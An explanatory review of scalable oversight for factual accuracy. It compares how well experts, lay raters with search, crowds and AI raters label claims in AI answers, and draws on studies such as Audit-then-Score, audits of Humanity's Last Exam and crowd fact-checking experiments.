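# Who should rate factual claims when the raters know less than the model

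## What is being rated, and when does a rater know less than the model?

Large language models answer factual questions in fluent prose that may contain errors. To count those errors, and to train models to make fewer of them, developers need labels that record which statements are accurate. These labels come from raters, who may be specialists in the subject, lay people recruited online, or other AI systems. Models now know more about medicine, law or physics than many of the people who rate them, which casts doubt on the labels. Researchers treat this problem as part of *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind said that factual accuracy is a good test case because people already find it hard to rate, and because the truth is arguably more objective than a judgement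 of quality or preference.

### From an answer to a label

Suppose a user asks whether a parent who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, can safely take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The INR is the blood test that doctors use to set the warfarin dose. A model gives this invented answer, which cites an invented trial:

> Ibuprofen can raise the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin, even when their INR does not change. In a 2019 trial, adding ibuprofen to warfarin doubled the share of patients who had a serious bleed, from 2% to 4%. That is one extra bleed for every 25 patients who took both drugs.

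Suppose also that the first two sentences are true. The last one is false, because a rise from 2% to 4% means two extra bleeds per 100 patients, or one in 50. The model counted every bleed among patients taking both drugs, including those that warfarin alone would have caused.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how the claims in such an answer are labelled. A language model first splits the answer into claims that a rater can check one at a time. It replaces pronouns and restores missing context, so that "That is one extra bleed" would become a full statement about ibuprofen, warfarin and the 2019 trial. A search then collects up to ten web pages per claim from a fixed list of accountable sources, such as government sites and newspapers. The list leaves out two fact-checking sites because their articles might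 give away the verdict. Three annotators read the question, the whole answer and the pages, and each marks the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

When the three labels are merged, a label based on evidence overrides a finding of no evidence. If two annotators find nothing about the trial and the third finds the published figures, the claim counts as supported. If annotators disagree between "supported" and "refuted", the majority decides, and two further annotators discuss the few cases that remain unresolved. The result is the *gold label*, which researchers treat as correct when they measure another rater's accuracy. Labelling cost about $7.50 per claim.

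Niwa and colleagues also attach to each label a date and the claim's importance to the question. The date is needed because a statement such as "Alice is the CEO of Company X" can be true in January and false in June. As an example of importance, if someone asks whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, a mistake about the call itself matters more than a mistake about hospital fees. In the warfarin answer, the INR sentence responds to the user's question, and the other two only add detail.

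Other researchers label whole sentences. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, do this to avoid the noise from imperfect splitting, and they give each sentence the label of its worst part. If the model had joined its last two sentences with a comma, the correct trial figures would have received the same label as the faulty arithmetic. AI raters usually follow the same steps as human raters. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two widely used systems. SAFE splits an answer into facts, searches the web for each one and judges it against the results, while VeriScore first sets aside claims that nobody could verify.

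The labels then become a number. The simplest score is the share of accurate claims, here two out of three. In training, the number serves as a reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, compute it as

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μQ

where T is the number of claims and F the number that the rater accepts. Q is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count, since a reward for precision alone would favour very short answers. The training procedure samples several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares this graded reward with a binary one, which can take only two values.

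With correct labels, the precision term for the warfarin answer is 2/(3 + 1), or 0.5. A rater who misses the arithmetic mistake raises it to 0.75, and training then encourages the mistake. If the same rater also wrongly rejects the INR sentence, the term falls back to the correct value of 0.5, even though two of the three labels are wrong.

### Three ways to be worse placed than the model

A rater may know too little about the subject. Someone without medical training who checks the INR sentence might find a reliable page stating that ibuprofen leaves the INR unchanged, and conclude that the two drugs do not interact. The rater has understood the page, which is correct, but does not know that the INR doesn't measure the work of platelets, the blood cells that ibuprofen hinders. The remedy is a rater with the right training, or an assistant that explains what the test measures. Trained raters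 are hard to hire in large numbers. Huang and colleagues describe expertise as scarce and fragmented, so that checking claims even slightly outside a specialist's own field is much harder.

The trial sentence is hard to rate for a different reason. A pharmacist cannot confirm the figures of 2% and 4% from general knowledge, but anyone with the article can look them up. This rater lacks sources, and the remedy is better *verification access*, such as a search tool, a journal subscription, or a quotation from the relevant page. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) call this gap information asymmetry in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In some tests, they create it deliberately by showing an article to the arguing AI systems but not to the judge.

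A rater who trusts the trial figures needs no other source to check the one-in-25 sentence, but may lack the skill or time to follow the reasoning. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) created a shortage of time in the laboratory for *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* by giving people five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The shortage can be far worse outside the laboratory. Huang and colleagues note that one claim in an AI-written research report can take hours to verify, and a single report may contain hundreds of claims. More time helps, as does sharing the work among several people. A *critique*, a written account of what is wrong with an answer, can direct the rater to the faulty step.

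These disadvantages often occur together, but fixing one may not fix another. The lay rater in the INR example had a good source and still went wrong. Likewise, if a method helps judges in an experiment who cannot see a text, that shows it can pass on information, but it may still fail judges who can read everything and cannot follow it. Kenton and colleagues therefore add tests in mathematics, logic and science in which both sides see the same material. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also uses no hidden text and relies on the difference in ability between a strong model and its judges.

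### Which mistakes raters make

A *random error* can go in either direction and affects claims unpredictably, as when a tired rater misreads a percentage. A *systematic error* goes in the same direction on the same kind of claim. For example, if most lay raters would also have divided 100 by 4, most will accept the one-in-25 sentence. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning among the causes of systematic error. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, studies one of these causes, the tendency to favour whatever fits an existing belief.

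Pooling labels removes random error but can make systematic error worse. If raters err independently and each labels a claim correctly 80% of the time, a majority of three will be right about 90% of the time. But if each of these raters has a 70% chance of accepting the one-in-25 sentence, a majority of three accepts it 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven 92% of the time. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a paper by researchers at the institute, concludes that any procedure that consults people can reduce noise by asking more often, but has to ask different questions to deal with systematic error. Agreement among raters doesn't prove much either, because it cannot reveal a blind spot they share, as Huang and colleagues point out.

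Mistakes also differ in direction. *False acceptance* means labelling an inaccurate claim as accurate, and *false rejection* means labelling an accurate claim as inaccurate. A rater who knows less than the model can falsely accept a claim because its arithmetic looks plausible, or falsely reject one because they can't find a source. False rejection also depends partly on how researchers count labels. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters could mark a sentence as "unsupported" or "disputed", and the analysis treated both as "inaccurate". Under that rule, a rater who marked a true sentence "unsupported" because they could not find the warfarin trial would have been counted as rejecting it.

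Overall accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, does not show the direction of a rater's errors. Two raters might each label the same 100 claims, 80 of them accurate and 20 inaccurate.

| | Lenient rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate claims accepted (of 80) | 80 | 66 |
| False rejections | 0 | 14 |
| Inaccurate claims rejected (of 20) | 4 | 18 |
| False acceptances | 16 | 2 |
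| Overall accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Balanced accuracy | 60% | 86% |

The lenient rater misses four in five errors but has the same overall accuracy as the strict rater. Someone who accepted every claim without reading it would be 80% accurate. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends the measure in the last row, which averages the success rate on accurate claims with the success rate on inaccurate ones. Accepting every claim would score 50% on this measure, the same as random guessing.

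Their argument rests on how developers use the labels to compare two models. The gap in a rater's labels equals the true gap multiplied by a factor, which is the share of inaccurate claims the rater rejects minus the share of accurate claims the rater rejects. That factor is 0.2 for the lenient rater and 0.725 for the strict one. If one model makes false claims ten percentage points more often than another, the lenient rater's labels will show a gap of two points and the strict rater's a gap of about seven. The calculation assumes that a rater errs at the same rates on both models. Balanced accuracy also gives the two success rates equal weight, but the developer of a medical chatbot may worry far more about accepting false claims than about rejecting true ones. For such uses, the two error rates are worth reporting separately.

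### Comparing raters by sandwiching

Researchers have tried many ways of rating claims. Experts can label claims in their own field, and lay raters can check claims with a search engine. In a *debate*, two AI systems or people argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may ask questions. A panel pools the labels of several raters, with or without discussion. An *AI rater* labels claims itself, often after searching the web. *Confidence routing* keeps the AI rater's label where its confidence is high and sends the other claims to people. An AI assistant can also give a person a critique or the evidence it has found and let them choose the label.

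To test any of these, researchers need raters who are worse placed than the model and a way to know when those raters are right. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) provides for both by proposing to "sandwich" a model between people who are less capable than it at some task and people who are more capable. The less capable group has to find a method that reproduces the more capable group's judgements. In one example, experts in economics or physics train a model to answer long questions in their field, and people who know very little about the field then try to match the result by other means.

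For the warfarin answer, lay raters would label the three sentences with help such as a critique. Clinical pharmacists with the trial report in hand would label the same sentences to provide the gold labels. The method succeeds to the extent that it closes the gap between the two sets of labels. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same measure to software, where the weak supervisors are users who cannot fully specify or check the program they want.

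Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental protocol in which non-experts may take no help from the experts while they work, not even from texts the experts wrote earlier. The experts only evaluate the outcome at the end. This rule puts the non-experts in the position of people who face a model that no expert can check. Fact-checking studies usually relax the rule, since a lay rater with a search engine is reading what experts have written. Bowman and colleagues also relax their protocol by allowing an answer key to replace the experts when a test has one.

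Either way, somebody has to know the answer. Jain and colleagues expect gold labels from experts to become harder to collect as AI improves, and suspect that some domains, such as moral reasoning, may already lack a good way of getting them. In the discussion under *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a reader asked how anyone could measure the rate of human error on questions without a known answer. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide a better answer to compare with. This makes more questions checkable, but some will still be too hard for the best available team. Bowman and colleagues hope that methods which succeed under expert scrutiny will earn enough trust to be used without it, but a sandwiching experiment cannot test whether they work without experts, because the test would need the missing experts. The experiment also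 inherits the experts' mistakes. If the pharmacists miss the arithmetic error in the one-in-25 sentence, a lay rater who caught it will be scored as wrong.

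## How accurate are subject experts?

Most tests of other raters treat experts' labels as the correct answers, so a rater who catches an expert's mistake is marked wrong. Experts do far better than non-experts on exams such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where experts scored 65% and skilled non-experts with web access scored 34%. Rating the claims in an AI system's answer differs from taking an exam because an exam question usually contains what the candidate needs, whereas a claim in a research report may rest on several papers that the rater first has to find and read.

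### Specialists working alone

Huang and colleagues measured how well specialists check factual claims in their own fields. They recruited PhD students with first-author publications, in subjects from control theory to public health, and asked each to write six research questions. Three "deep research" systems, which search the web and compile long reports, answered the questions. Each student then chose one report from each system, picking those they felt most confident checking. The students earned about $30 an hour on average, and full payment depended on passing a hidden quality check.

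The experts labelled about 40 sentences from each report. The sample favoured sentences that were central to the report or that an automatic checker had doubted. About a quarter of the sentences were hidden tests with known answers. Huang and colleagues made each false test sentence by altering a genuine one, so they only had to confirm that the change had introduced an error. In one they swapped the papers credited with two findings about antibiotic resistance, and in another they changed the share of soil bacteria carrying a resistance gene from one in 1,000 to one in 300. The true test sentences were unaltered, had a citation and a narrow scope, and had been compared with the cited source by a language model and then by a person.

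Working alone, the experts labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they reported high confidence in their labels.

The 60.8% score mostly measures how often the experts noticed a planted error, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims were deliberately false. A rater who rejected everything would have scored 84%, and one who accepted everything 16%. The score therefore doesn't mean that specialists get two in five ordinary claims wrong. The experts labelled 87 claims correctly, so they caught between 64 (53%) of the false claims, if they accepted all 23 of the others, and 87 (73%), if they wrongly rejected all 23.

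On a more natural mix of claims, the same experts would look much better. Leaving out the planted errors, 27% of the test claims were unsupported. An expert who caught 53% of the errors in that mix and accepted every true claim would be right 87% of the time. The labels would still flatter the model. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the share of answers that a rater marks as correct as

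sθ + α(1 − θ)

where θ is the model's true accuracy, s the share of correct answers that the rater accepts, and α the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts. With θ at 0.73, s at 1 and α at 0.47, the result is about 0.86. A developer who relied on this expert would believe that the model was wrong 14% of the time, when the real figure was 27%.

The planted errors may also have been easier or harder to spot than the mistakes AI systems make by themselves, although Huang and colleagues modelled them on real failures from a pilot study. The sample of experts was small too, since the 15 reports in the test set, at three per expert, were the work of about five people.

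These experts knew their subjects and could search the literature, so they mainly lacked time and attention. The project took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim, including later rounds of checking and a set of computer science reports that the team labelled in-house. In the pilot study, annotators concentrated well on the first several claims, then got worse as the session went on.

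### Audit-then-Score

Huang and colleagues then changed the experts' task. Their procedure, Audit-then-Score, starts from the labels and reasons that the experts gave when working alone. An AI rater checks the same claims by searching the literature. When its verdict differs from the current label, it submits the verdict with its evidence. An auditor, in this case the expert, compares this rationale with the existing one and changes the label only if the new rationale has stronger evidence or reasoning. The AI rater is scored only after this audit, so it isn't penalized for a correct verdict if the expert has accepted that the old label was wrong.

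In the warfarin example, suppose a pharmacist had accepted the sentence about one extra bleed for every 25 patients. The AI rater would dispute the label and show why the figure should be one in 50. The pharmacist would then only have to check a subtraction, rather than notice the error unaided.

The experts went through three such rounds, each with a stronger AI rater. The first was a general-purpose search agent, the second an agent built for this task, and the third the same agent running on a newer model, GPT-5. The experts did not know how good each rater was, and they were told in their instructions that both the AI labels and their own contained errors. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first round, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

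For the first round, Huang and colleagues also recorded who corrected or misled whom.

| Expert alone | AI rater | Expert after audit | What happened | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | AI rater corrected the expert | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Expert kept a wrong label | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Expert resisted a wrong verdict | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | AI rater misled the expert | 2.8% |
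| Right | Right | Right | Both right throughout | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both wrong throughout | 11.2% |

Across all rows, the AI rater alone was right on about 73% of the claims, the expert alone on 61%, and the expert after the audit on 80%. The expert and the AI rater disagreed on 63 claims, and after the audit the expert was right on 51 of these, or 81%. Deferring to the AI rater would have been right on 40. So the experts were weighing the arguments, and they were much better at this than at finding errors unaided.

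When the expert and the AI rater make the same mistake, nobody raises a dispute and the wrong label stays. So even a perfect auditor could not have exceeded 89% accuracy in the first round (last row).

Huang and colleagues found a similar limit when they replaced the experts with AI auditors. Each of the three AI raters audited the other two, and in every pairing the result was more accurate than the audited system alone. It made little difference whether the stronger system audited the weaker one or the reverse. The researchers concluded that the available evidence limited the auditors more than their skill at judging it did. An auditor can pick the better of two rationales, but further gains depend on an AI rater finding new evidence.

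It is harder to tell how much of the rise to 90.9% is due to the experts. They saw the same claims up to four times, and no comparison group took a second look without AI help. The AI raters were also improving. The GPT-5 version by itself matched 87.2% of the final labels in the full test set, though its arguments had helped to settle those labels. By the third round, the experts may have been improving only slightly on the AI rater's verdicts. They also saw those verdicts alongside the evidence, and the results might have been different if they had seen the evidence alone.

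### Errors in expert-written answer keys

Benchmarks with questions and answers written by experts are a second source of evidence on how often experts are wrong. The best-studied case is *Humanity's Last Exam*, for which Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 very hard questions from specialists in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. The specialists had to show that leading AI models failed their questions. Other experts then reviewed the submissions, but did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

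FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025. It estimated that published papers directly contradicted 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 percentage points. One question asked how long a single-dose ampoule may be used after it is opened in a sterile environment, and the answer key gave one hour. FutureHouse read the pharmacy standard as allowing an hour only for vials and requiring ampoules to be used immediately. The audit combined human review with AI analysis, and the company later released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

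Phan and colleagues replied with their own reviews. Experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of questions overall, and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before an answer counts as doubtful. The team also ran a bug bounty to find faulty questions after the release, and has started HLE-Rolling, a version it intends to keep updating.

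*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later audited the whole exam. The team asked outside specialists to check each question, compared the answer with repeated attempts by several AI models, and left the decision to in-house experts. Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged. The team repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, often because nobody available had the right expertise. Not all of these questions had wrong answers, since some repairs only fixed notation or the explanation. About half of the questions that failed the first check had valid answers.

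One of the wrong answers shows how expertise can mislead. Some language models run faster because a small model drafts the next words and a larger one accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the drafts should be accepted if the same model played both roles. According to the answer key, some would be rejected, because drafting and checking use slightly different arithmetic on the hardware. Only an engineer would know that detail, but the question was about the algorithm, which would accept every draft.

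Such errors in the gold labels can make a model seem less capable than it is. After Zhai and colleagues corrected the wording or answers of some text-only questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy on those questions rose from 14% to 52%, and its accuracy on the full set of text-only questions rose from 33% to 43%. Part of this rise may be circular, because AI models helped identify the faulty answers and suggest repairs, although experts made the final decisions.

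The exam accepted only questions that AI models failed, which concentrates errors, so none of these figures is a specialist's ordinary error rate. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write such questions. As an invented example, suppose experts submit 100 questions and get ten of the answers wrong. If AI models solve 70% of the 90 sound questions, 27 of those remain. The models' answers will rarely match a wrong key, so all ten faulty questions will probably remain too. Ten of the 37 remaining questions would then be faulty, which raises the error rate from 10% to 27%.

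Expert-labelled datasets without such a rule also contain errors. Huang and colleagues ran their AI rater on 200 sentences from ExpertQA, a collection of AI answers to experts' own questions. They used only sentences that the original experts had marked as definitely correct or definitely incorrect. The AI rater's verdict differed from the expert label on 90 of them. New experts, who saw neither verdict, rated 30 of the disputed sentences and agreed with the AI rater on 28. However, these experts could use search engines and AI tools, which may have led them to some of the same errors as the AI rater.

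The result was more even on SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with evidence from paper abstracts. The AI rater disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of these cases, the quoted evidence did not support the label. For example, the dataset marked as true the claim that the gene *CHEK2* is not associated with breast cancer, but the cited study had ruled out a link only for the gene's common variants. Experts could not decide seven of the other 17 cases, and they preferred the AI rater's explanation in four of the remaining ten. Both checks looked only at disputed labels, so they could not reveal errors that the AI rater shared with the original experts.

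### What agreement between experts can show

Many projects have no hidden claims or later audits. They ask a second expert instead and report how often the two agree. But the same agreement rate can come from very different levels of accuracy. Two raters who label claims as true or false will agree about 75% of the time if each is right 85% of the time and they err independently. They will also agree 75% of the time if each is right only half the time but they usually make the same mistakes.

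Agreement can also be high because almost every item gets the same label. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two physicians judged whether an AI system had sorted health questions into reasonable categories. They agreed on 92% to 95% of the questions, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0 (no better than chance) and 0.18. Kappa was low because both physicians found nearly every category reasonable. Two people who each said yes to a random 97% of questions would agree 94% of the time without reading them. The physicians' agreement is therefore weak evidence of whether they judged carefully. The low kappa doesn't prove they were careless, since the categories may have been good.

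Physicians who rate AI answers agree much less often. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, includes 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a response meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and that agreement between pairs of physicians ranged from 55% to 75%. Most of the criteria concern what a good answer should contain, so some of the disagreement is legitimate difference of opinion rather than factual error.

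Hiring different physicians would probably not have reduced disagreement much. Differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in the labels, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Borgohain and Mariathas found no benefit from rating within one's own specialty either, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases, so they may have missed a real benefit. Missing information mattered more. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded as when the case was clear, but they hardly changed when the medicine itself was uncertain. Still, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest depended on the individual case in ways nothing they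 measured could predict.

Agreement was higher in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), where physicians scored AI answers to clinical cases. They agreed with each other 77% of the time on one set of cases and 88% on a set from an emergency room. The best AI rater agreed with the physicians slightly more often, at 82% and 91%. That doesn't make it more accurate than a physician, because a system can score well by predicting what most physicians would say, including the mistakes they share. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study of real patient cases in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI raters. It recommends keeping physicians as the reference and testing an AI rater against them separately on each criterion, which is a sensible precaution even though a difference in ratings doesn't show who was right.

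### Scarce specialists and where to use them

A second opinion is also less useful when the second expert works slightly outside the field. In the pilot study by Huang and colleagues, a specialist in reinforcement learning for language models was slower and made more errors on a report about models that retrieve documents, and the reverse was also true. Researchers who had moved to a new topic could also be less familiar with the latest papers in their old one. Professors often missed details that PhD students caught. On unfamiliar material, second annotators tended to defer to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

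At $30 an hour, 400 hours of expert time for 944 claims comes to about $13 per claim, compared with the $7.50 that Niwa and colleagues paid for their labels. Most of the money went on the least productive part of the work. On the test set, the first round, in which experts labelled all 621 claims alone, took 65.5% of their time and produced the 60.8% score. The three audit rounds added 30 percentage points in the remaining 34.5% of the time. Each audit round took less time than the one before because fewer claims needed attention (361, then 247, then 182). In a simulation, auditing a random three quarters of the disputes gave 89.5% after the last round, and auditing one quarter gave 76.2%.

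Huang and colleagues did not test skipping the first round and paying experts only to settle disputes. The experts may have been good auditors partly because they had already spent hours with the reports. But other results also suggest that specialists recognise errors much more easily than they find them. About a month after the audits, the team showed the experts the hidden claims and explained how it had made them. The experts, who had got two in five of those labels wrong when they worked alone, now confirmed 99.3% of them. This was an easy test, because the explanation pointed straight to each error.

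Experts therefore seem most useful when they decide between well-evidenced cases for and against a claim, rather than label long lists of claims unaided and under time pressure. The claims that nobody disputes still need some check. For future versions of the benchmark, Huang and colleagues plan to let AI auditors handle most updates, keep testing the labels against hidden claims, and bring the experts back whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

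## How far can lay raters with search tools get?

There are too few specialists to check most of what models write, so developers often rely on lay raters with a search engine. Much of the evidence on how well such raters do comes from experiments on news articles, because social media companies ran short of professional fact-checkers before AI developers did. Participants judge whole articles rather than claims in an AI answer, but the task is similar when a headline makes one factual claim.

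### Small groups against professional fact-checkers

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Facebook supplied articles that its algorithms had flagged for checking, and the team chose 207 whose headline or first sentence made a factual claim. Each participant read only the headline and first sentence of 20 articles and rated each on seven scales, including accuracy and trustworthiness. They took about 36 seconds per article and did no research. Three professional fact-checkers read the same articles in full and researched them online.

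The three fact-checkers often disagreed. When asked to label each article true, misleading or false, or to say they were not sure, all three gave the same answer for only 49.3% of the articles. On the finer scales, the average correlation between two fact-checkers' ratings was 0.62. The average rating of eight lay people, four Democrats and four Republicans, correlated with the average fact-checker rating at 0.58 when participants could also see who had published the article. The difference between 0.58 and 0.62 was small enough to be due to chance. With 22 lay people, the correlation rose to 0.66.

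The lay groups "matched" the fact-checkers in that their ratings followed the professionals' ratings about as closely as the professionals' ratings followed one another. This measures only agreement, since nobody had an independent answer key to show who was right. The standard is also easier to meet where professionals disagree more. The lay groups agreed with the fact-checkers about equally on political and non-political articles, and looked stronger on politics only because the fact-checkers' correlation with one another was lower there (0.56, compared with 0.69 on non-political articles).

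Lay raters did best on articles that the fact-checkers agreed about. Given one article that the fact-checkers had called true and one that they had not, a group of 26 lay raters rated the true one higher 90% to 92% of the time if the fact-checkers had been unanimous about both, and 74% to 78% of the time if the fact-checkers had been divided. Allen and colleagues warn that individual participants often misjudged headlines even when the group did well.

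The comparison favours the lay groups in one respect. As Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Allen and colleagues compared the groups with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with just one colleague. An average is easier to predict, because individual quirks partly cancel out. If any two fact-checkers correlate at 0.62, a fourth of the same quality should correlate with the average of the other three at about

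0.62 × √(3 / (1 + 2 × 0.62)) ≈ 0.72

which is higher than the 0.66 for 22 lay people. When Allen and colleagues scored both against a single fact-checker, even 50 lay people did slightly worse than another fact-checker. That is still a good result for people who had read two sentences, and a group of ten cost only about $0.90 per article.

### Why a second study found weaker crowds

*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) found less encouraging results. About 90 Americans and several professional fact-checkers judged each of 135 popular articles from outlets with a record of publishing false stories, within 72 hours of publication. The fact-checkers' most common answer counted as correct. *A Modest Ox*, by the same researchers in Tech Policy Press, reports that randomly chosen crowds were correct on less than 63% of the articles, while a single fact-checker agreed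 with the others on 72.8%. Crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining the answers reached 68%, close to a benchmark of 69.4% on the articles used in that test.

Resnick and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap by having new lay raters and four journalists rate articles from both studies. Part of the gap comes from scoring. On a like-for-like comparison, the crowds in both studies did somewhat worse than a single professional, so the studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Chance may account for more of the gap, because with only 135 articles, each score in the study by Godel and colleagues has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

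Choosing articles from less reliable outlets made the task harder for journalists as well as lay raters. On 98 such articles, the lay raters agreed less with the journalists than they did on the rest of the collection, and the journalists also agreed less with one another. An earlier version of the paper, *Informed Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation* (2021), reports a correlation of 0.47 between two journalists on these articles, compared with 0.65 on the whole collection. Panels of 19 or more lay raters still predicted a journalist's ratings better than three other journalists did. Harder articles can therefore explain why all the scores were low in the study by Godel and colleagues, but not why the crowds did worse than the professionals.

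Showing people the full article rather than the headline also doesn't explain Godel and colleagues' result, because Resnick and colleagues did the same and found that eight lay raters who did no research outperformed a single journalist.

However, the studies collected judgements at different times. Godel and colleagues wanted them while a story was still spreading, often before anyone had published a correction. Resnick and colleagues collected theirs weeks to months after publication, and many of the articles in the study by Allen and colleagues were months or years old. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) notes that earlier crowd experiments also used older statements, so evidence about them was often already online. Studies that collect ratings late may therefore overstate how well lay raters would do on a claim about last week's news or a model's summary of a new scientific paper.

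Timing may not explain all of the improvement. Resnick and colleagues also spent months refining the rating form, and they excluded people who failed a quiz on the instructions or got fewer than two of four political knowledge questions right. Godel and colleagues found that knowledgeable raters did better, so this screening may have produced some of the improvement. To separate the effects of timing and screening, someone would have to give the same screened raters the same articles both immediately and months later.

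### When searching helps and when it misleads

Allen and colleagues did not let lay raters search, so their results cannot show what a search engine adds. Resnick and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three groups. The first group only read the article. The second also had to search for evidence for or against it and submit the best link. The third reviewed links that the second group had found. The table shows the number of lay raters, rounded up, needed to predict a journalist's ratings as well as one, two or three other journalists did.

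| Journalists to match | Read the article only | Searched for evidence | Reviewed others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Two | More than 54 | 8 | 14 |
| Three | More than 54 | 16 | More than 54 |

Searching halved the number of lay raters needed to match one journalist, and only groups that searched could match three journalists. Raters who reviewed shared links agreed more with one another, but larger groups of them did worse than groups of searchers, possibly because the same links led many of them to the same mistakes.

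Some of the benefit may have come from the people rather than the searching, since those who remained in the search task may have been more careful to begin with. The task was more demanding, and more people dropped out or failed the instructions quiz. The team had to assign 2,185 people to it to get 622 who qualified, compared with 1,530 for the reading task.

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found that searching can also make people more likely to believe false articles. They ran five experiments on popular news articles, using the most common verdict of professional fact-checkers as the gold label. In the first, people who weren't encouraged to search rated false or misleading articles "true" about 30% of the time. Encouragement to search raised this by 5.7 percentage points.

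The second experiment asked people to judge an article, search, and judge it again. After searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly called a false article false changed their answer to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false". The third experiment repeated this with new people and the same articles at least three months later. The effect was almost as large, so waiting for fact-checks to appear did not solve the problem.

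In the fifth experiment, a browser plug-in recorded what people typed into Google and which results they saw. Searching raised belief in false articles among people who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable news sites, but made no detectable difference among people who saw only very reliable sites. Aslett and colleagues explain this with *data voids*, topics or phrases for which a search engine returns little credible material, so the first results may repeat the false story.

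Whether someone ended up in a data void often depended on how they worded their search. One article claimed that COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates were causing an "engineered famine" in the United States. Of the searches that included the full phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered". Reliable outlets had little reason to use the full phrase. More generally, 77% of searches that copied a false article's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to copy the headline.

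Lay raters also tend not to look far. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), crowd workers checked politicians' statements with a customised search engine and usually took their evidence from the first page of results, though not always from the top link. A poor first page is therefore likely to affect their ratings. However, Aslett and colleagues did not assign search results at random, so the people who saw unreliable sites may have differed from the others in ways that also affected what they believed.

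Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles. The next table gives the changes in percentage points. The last column is half the difference between the other two, which is the change in balanced accuracy if "could not determine" counts as not accepting the article.

| Experiment | True articles rated true | False articles rated true | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searchers compared with others | +7.2 | +5.7 | +0.8 |
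| 2. Before and after searching | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.5 |
| 3. As 2, but months after publication | +4.7 | +6.6 | −1.0 |
| 4. As 2, with COVID-19 articles | +3.0 | +6.7 | −1.9 |
| 5. Searchers compared with others, with the plug-in | +15.0 | +10.7 | +2.2 |

Balanced accuracy hardly changed in any of them. Searching mostly made people more lenient, and its effect on how well they could tell true articles from false ones was much less clear. This is still a problem for a developer worried about false acceptance, because a rater who finds three sites repeating a mistake will label it accurate with more confidence than before searching.

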